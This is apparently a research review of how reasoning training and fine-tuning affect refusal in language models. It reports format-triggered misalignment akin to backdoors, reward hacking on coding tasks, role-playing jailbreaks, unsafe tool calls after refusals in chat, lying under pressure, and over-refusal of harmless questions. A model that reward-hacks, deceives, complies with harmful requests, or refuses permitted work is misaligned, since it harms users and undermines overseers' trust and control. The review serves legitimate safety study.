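Training on agentic scenarios very like the tests, with the misbehaviour filtered out, lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The most successful data were a much smaller set of ordinary chats in which the assistant gives a user careful advice about an ethical dilemma. Training on these lowered the rate to about 1%, although the chats had no tools and the assistant faced no dilemma of its own. Safety training in chat can therefore carry over to a very different format, and its content may matter more than how closely it resembles the test.

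#### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can refuse a request in chat but still select an unsafe tool call for it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat refusals with tool selection in five models and found that this happened for as many as 66% of the requests a model had refused in chat. The activation signal behind refusal was weaker during tool selection in four of the five models. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so the weaker signal doesn't fully explain them.

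*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that fine-tuning on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the data, sometimes reduces searches on harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that led to a search fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 54.8 in Hermes-3, but by only 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These were single runs, and the method didn't work cleanly in every model. How far refusal carries over from plain text to tool calls seems to depend on the model as much as on the formats.

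### When the training format becomes a trigger

Supervised experiments show that a change in behaviour can stay almost hidden until the prompt asks for a particular format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The original model gave no misaligned answers with that prompt.

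Training on the chat data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate was near zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. An evaluation that used only ordinary chat would have missed this small remaining effect.

One would expect this pattern if a model learned one manner for code and another for conversation, but RL might not produce it as strongly. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that instructed it to answer wrongly. The answers came from either GPT-4.1 itself or another model. When they later asked unrelated questions with the same system prompt, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own text and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Similar but harmless system prompts had no effect on the version trained on its own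 text.

RL also trains a model on its own text, so it may create weaker triggers than supervised training does. In a similar comparison, training models on their own text greatly reduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

RL-trained behaviour can also be quite independent of the prompt. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) used RL to teach a model to complete computer tasks without using more access than it needed. The training prompt was long and included reminders to be careful. After training, the model completed 97.63% of the test tasks safely, both with the full prompt and without the reminders. Cutting the prompt to one line lowered that share by only 0.24 points. This was a milder change than moving from maths to chat, because the tasks stayed the same, but it shows that RL doesn't automatically tie a behaviour to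 the wording of the training prompt.

### How far these designs are from ordinary reasoning RL

In Khursheed and colleagues' main experiment, a quarter of the prompts were harmful requests phrased as maths, and harmful answers to them earned higher reward. In the reward-hacking experiments, cheating earned higher reward. A reward only for correct maths favours neither harmful answers nor cheating. These results therefore show that RL can make refusal depend on format, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

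Khursheed and colleagues' control run is more informative about benign training. They replaced the harmful maths-phrased requests with harmless or borderline ones in plain words and kept everything else the same. A quarter of the prompts were still phrased as maths, but none of those were harmful. After 60 steps, the character-trained models' harmful-answer rate on maths-phrased requests had risen only to about 8%, the level of gpt-oss-20b before any of this training, and their responses to plain requests stayed safe.

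So learning to be helpful with benign maths-phrased requests may have reduced some of the extra caution that character training had added. The result was far below the 51–71% seen when the reward covered harmful requests. The control still isn't reasoning RL, because the reward came from a judge rating helpfulness instead of a program checking answers. The training also included plain harmful requests and rewarded refusing them, which could have preserved refusal.

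Two other control runs used rewards closer to those in RLVR. Khursheed and colleagues trained two of the character-trained models for 50 steps on fixing bugs in real software, with tests that the models couldn't edit. Before training, the models had almost always favoured American companies. Afterwards, one did so 59.5% of the time and the other 77.0%. Lying under pressure rose from about 18% to 25.2% in one and 22.7% in the other. Harmful actions in agentic tests did not increase.

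A reward for working code can therefore weaken trained character traits that have nothing to do with code. The preference for America was a recent and rather odd addition, whereas refusal has been trained far more, so it may be harder to remove. The results reported for these two runs cover hacking, honesty, preferences and agentic behaviour, but not refusal of harmful requests. Running StrongREJECT on the same two models, in plain words and in the maths phrasing, would address the question much more directly than the experiment that rewarded harmful answers.

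## Whether restoring the persona, the format or a safety step restores refusal

If reasoning training lowers refusal by removing the assistant persona or the format in which the model learned to refuse, then restoring what was lost should restore refusal. Researchers have tried several such repairs, and most of them work, but most also give the model new examples of safe behaviour, which can raise refusal whatever lowered it. One repair restores only the persona, but its developers tested it against jailbreaks and troubling conversations, not against the effects of reasoning training. None of the repairs was applied to a chat model that had lost its refusals through reasoning RL.

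### Holding a model near the assistant

After measuring the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues used it to stop models from drifting. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum projection on the axis. If an activation falls below the minimum, the method raises it just enough:

new activation = old activation + (minimum − projection) × Assistant Axis,

where the axis has length 1. Suppose the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the minimum is 3. An activation of (1, 2) has a projection of 0.6×1 + 0.8×2 = 2.2, which is 0.8 too low. Adding 0.8 times the axis gives (1.48, 2.64), whose projection is exactly 3. An activation that already projects to 5 stays as it is, whereas ordinary steering would push it further.

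Lu and colleagues capped activations in eight neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B, setting the minimum close to the default assistant's average position. They then tested both models on 1,100 of the role-playing jailbreaks they had used to test steering. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new ones.

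These prompts are a favourable case for the method because the change of persona is known to be the problem. Yet given how often these jailbreaks normally succeed, a 60% cut would still leave a harmful-answer rate of roughly 26% to 35%, far above the rate for similar questions without a character. Either the axis misses part of what the prompts change, or the minimum was too low to undo the change. So if capping failed to restore refusal in a reasoning model, a lost persona could still be the cause.

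Capping also doesn't always produce a refusal. In the conversation where a jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker, the capped model still accepted the role but suggested ethical alternatives or declined when asked for something harmful.

In these tests, a prompt displaced the persona while the weights stayed the same, and Qwen's thinking mode was off. Capping a chat model's activations before and after maths RL would be a more relevant test. Capping leaves assistant-like activations alone, so if the RL-trained model answered harmful requests while its activations stayed above the minimum, drift along this axis could not be the reason.

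Other changes at inference time have also restored refusal. Steering s1.1-7B towards perceived harmfulness worked, as did reinserting the assistant markers in several chat models, though the markers worked less well in one distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

### Rewarding good conduct during RL

Developers could instead strengthen the assistant's character during RL. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a standard RL mix with conversations in which the model is rewarded for good conduct. A language model wrote the conversations to cover 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one, a user wants to update the firmware of 620 working robots to make their lights look brighter for a VIP visit. Responses score higher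 if they propose a small, reversible trial.

The comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mix alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics such as deception, reward hacking and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. A version whose trait conversations were all about health did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

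Good conduct learned in conversation can therefore carry over to code. Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit on coding tasks, but those tasks rewarded the model for hacking.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also told both models to act as a source of bad medical guidance, and the trait-trained model's scores fell less. Its average across five health evaluations fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt describing a careful medical persona helped both models by about the same amount, so the training had not simply made the model ignore personas.

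In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On three broader alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model then lost 0.10 points on average, compared with 0.36 for a model from before RL. They acknowledge that this doesn't isolate the effect of the trait conversations, because they didn't put the model with standard RL through the same fine-tuning. Standard RL might give some of the protection by itself. That would fit poorly with the context-shift hypothesis, which implies that reasoning RL loosens the assistant persona.

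The study's main comparison is between two RL-trained models, so it doesn't show that standard RL had lowered refusal or done any other damage for the trait conversations to repair. The trait-trained model did refuse more often than the other model, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chat. But it also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, so refusal explains only part of the gain.

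In one control run, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven. Practice at being a helpful conversational assistant therefore did not improve conduct, which is some evidence against the idea that restoring the assistant's manner would be enough to restore refusal. However, the model may never have lost that manner, and the evaluations mostly covered honesty, health and following OpenAI's rules, not refusing plainly harmful requests.

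### Adding a harm check to the reasoning

In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) blame the order of steps in a reasoning model's thinking for compliance with harmful requests. Such models learn from solutions to maths and coding problems, which first work out what the problem asks and then solve it. The model follows the same steps when given a harmful request, and none of them involves deciding whether to help. This explanation is close to the context-shift hypothesis, but it concerns a habit of reasoning rather than the model's character.

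They began by checking whether reasoning models recognise harm. They started each model's thinking with a sentence about judging the query, stopped just before the verdict, and compared the probabilities of "harmful" and "benign" as the next word. On this measure, reasoning models ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, as chat models did. This is stronger evidence than Yong and Bach's similar finding, because Yong and Bach didn't test harmless requests.

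In and colleagues then tried prompting models to make the missing decision about whether a request was harmful before responding, either through an instruction or through a sentence inserted at the start of the model's thinking. Harmful answers remained common. When asked for a sexist email about a colleague, s1.1-3B described such an email as unethical and illegal, then wrote one because the user had requested it. After RL that rewarded harmful answers, most of the damage likewise remained when models were reminded of their constitution.

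This failure doesn't fit the simplest version of their explanation. The model carried out the missing step and correctly judged the request harmful, but it helped anyway. It seems to have lacked the link between that judgment and refusal.

#### Training on 1,000 examples

The repair, AltTrain, is supervised fine-tuning on about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. In every example, the thinking opens with the first sentence of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the second sentence, which is a judgement of whether the request is harmful. Harmful requests then get a fixed sentence to the effect that no further consideration is necessary, while harmless ones get the rest of R1's reasoning and its answer.

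The next table gives results for models distilled from R1 and for two s1.1 models. The harmful-answer rate is an average over two sets of plain requests and four sets of jailbreaks. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model declined.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 69.8% → 4.5% | 2.0% → 69.6% | 44.6% → 43.6% |
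| R1-distilled 7B | 82.2% → 14.3% | 0.0% → 31.6% | 84.6% → 84.6% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 83.5% → 4.8% | 0.4% → 14.0% | 72.4% → 74.4% |
| R1-distilled 14B | 78.8% → 6.4% | 0.8% → 20.8% | 84.0% → 84.8% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 82.5% → 3.7% | 0.0% → 11.2% | 85.6% → 84.2% |
| s1.1-3B | 86.4% → 19.4% | 0.0% → 6.0% | 53.2% → 51.0% |
| s1.1-14B | 89.7% → 6.7% | 0.0% → 14.0% | 80.4% → 80.6% |

Maths performance barely fell, but over-refusal rose, especially in the smallest model, which refused more than two thirds of the harmless questions. With 3,000 examples, over-refusal fell to 2.4% in both the 7B and 8B models, and harmful answers did not increase.

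#### Whether the check does the work

In and colleagues also removed each step from the training examples in turn. Reasoning accuracy here is the average over three maths benchmarks and one coding benchmark. Each cell gives the 7B model's result first and the 8B model's second.

| Training examples | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 82.2% / 83.5% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 72.6% / 58.1% |
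| All three steps | 14.3% / 4.8% | 31.6% / 14.0% | 69.5% / 59.8% |
| No opening sentence about the problem | 1.7% / 1.6% | 20.4% / 14.0% | 70.5% / 56.3% |
| No harm check | 31.5% / 15.6% | 18.8% / 19.8% | 71.5% / 59.4% |
| No final step | 8.5% / 4.1% | 45.2% / 18.0% | 64.7% / 59.3% |

Removing the harm check reduced safety the most, which is why In and colleagues consider it essential. But training without it still produced most of the improvement. In the 7B model, the full training cut harmful answers by 67.9 points, and training without the check cut them by 50.7, about three quarters as much. In the 8B model, training without the check achieved 86% of the full reduction. The training examples for harmful requests still ended with a refusal to go further, and that seems to have been enough to teach most of the refusals.

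Two other results also show that a missing check can't be the whole explanation. DirectRefusal, whose examples contain only a fixed statement that the model should not answer, cut harmful answers to 7–12% in all five R1-distilled models, though it reduced reasoning accuracy more, most of all in the 7B model. When In and colleagues raised the number of harmless examples from 100 to 500, the harmful-answer rate rose back to about 73% in both models they tested, even though the examples still included the check. The balance between examples of refusing and examples of solving appears to matter more.

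Without the opening sentence about the problem, the 7B model's harmful-answer rate fell from 14.3% to 1.7%. This is the best evidence here that format affects refusal. A model that starts by restating the task may already be inclined to solve it by the time it judges the request. However, the thinking-block explanation also predicts this drop, since the sentence delays the decision to refuse.

All these models learned to reason from written examples, so the results don't show whether RL creates the same habit.

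### How much reasoning a refusal needs

If refusal depended on an assistant-like train of thought, the reasoning style of the safety examples should matter a lot. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) compared several styles in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned three R1-distilled models and Qwen3-14B on 1,000 safe responses to jailbreak prompts and 100 responses to harmless questions, changing only the reasoning style of the safe responses.

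- R1's ordinary reasoning came from responses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote unprompted and that a safety filter passed.
- Improved long reasoning also came from R1, but with instructions to assess risk first and refuse without wavering.
- Short reasoning came from GPT-4o, with instructions to be brief.
- Template reasoning ran through eight categories of harm, such as privacy and graphic violence, and answered yes or no to each.
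- No reasoning meant an empty thinking block and a stock apology.

The figures below are harmful-answer rates for 50 harmful questions, averaged over the plain questions and two kinds of jailbreak.

| Safety examples | R1-distilled 7B | R1-distilled 8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| R1's ordinary reasoning | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
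| Improved long reasoning | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short reasoning | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Template reasoning | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| No reasoning | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

Training on short or template reasoning restored refusal about as well as training on long reasoning. The template result is some evidence against a persona explanation, because the template is only a list of categories marked yes or no, and a model can evidently learn to refuse without sounding like a helpful assistant. Persona may still have contributed to the original loss of refusal, since the new training may have taught the model a second way to refuse without repairing the first.

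Training on R1's ordinary reasoning helped much less, even though every response had passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues traced this largely to a pattern in which R1 rejected the harmful core of a request, such as making a bomb, but hesitated over the harmless-looking part, such as whether to adopt the character that the jailbreak described. Removing the examples with this pattern, along with all the other risky ones, cut the 7B model's harmful-answer rate from 45% to 21%. Removing only the other risky examples made no difference. So the models learned to be partly willing to go along with jailbreaks from responses that were themselves safe.

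The stock apology failed in the R1-distilled models, but a study by In and colleagues found that DirectRefusal worked in the same models, even though it contains hardly more reasoning. The studies used different training prompts and settings, but one possible reason for the different results is where the refusal appears. DirectRefusal puts it inside the thinking, while the stock apology comes after an empty thinking block. If a distilled model fills its thinking block as usual, it is never in the situation where it learned to apologise. If this explanation is right, it is a small example of displaced refusal.

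Qwen3-14B fits this interpretation, because its developers had already taught it to answer after an empty thinking block. Training on the stock apologies taught it to refuse, but its score on a coding benchmark fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, as we would expect if it had also started to skip thinking on hard problems.

### Repair with 50 examples

Of the successful attempts, Yong and Bach's used the least safety data. Their version of s1.1-7B refused more than 95% of harmful requests after training with only 50 safety examples. These came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which the model reasons about written usage policies before it answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 and on graduate-level science questions did not fall.

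Yong and Bach mixed the safety examples with s1.1's 1,000 reasoning problems and trained again from the original Qwen chat model, which already refused reliably, rather than adding the examples to the finished s1.1 model. The result shows that a little safety data can preserve refusal during supervised reasoning training, but not that 50 examples would restore it afterwards.

Yong and Bach changed the markers around the thinking in their 50 safety examples to match those of s1.1, but they didn't try 50 examples in the old chat format. Without that comparison, we can't conclude from the small number of examples that refusal was intact all along and only needed to be connected to the new format. If refusal is tied to its context, examples in the chat format should protect chat answers and do little for answers with long reasoning.

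The 95% refusal rate also needs a control. Researchers could train a Qwen base model that had never learned to refuse on the same mix of 50 examples and 1,000 problems. If it also refused 95% of harmful requests, 50 examples would be enough to teach refusal from scratch, and the quick success in s1.1 would not show how much of its earlier refusal training had survived.

### An assistant's voice without safety content

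To test whether a model refuses less because it lost its persona or because it skips a safety step, researchers would need to restore one without the other, using training data that contains no refusals. They could start with a chat model that refuses less after maths RL and fine-tune three copies on the same harmless requests in the same reasoning format.

| Training examples | If a lost assistant voice is the cause | If a missing harm check is the cause |
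|---|---|---|
| Problem-solver's voice, no check | No change | No change |
| Assistant's voice, no check | Refusal returns | No change |
| Problem-solver's voice, with a check that finds the request harmless | No change | Refusal returns |

The pre-RL version of the model could write the answers in the assistant's voice, and the researchers could then remove any warnings or remarks about ethics. If refusal came back with the voice, that would fit the prediction by Marks and colleagues that training one of a character's habits brings back related ones.

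The first copy is a control, because fine-tuning on harmless data often lowers refusal by itself, as Lyu and colleagues and Budathoki and colleagues found. The second copy might therefore refuse more than the first but no more than the RL-trained model did. The third copy could fail simply because it learned to call every request harmless, so the researchers should read its verdicts on harmful requests. They should also measure all three copies on the Assistant Axis, using identical text, to confirm that the second has regained the persona as well as the writing style.
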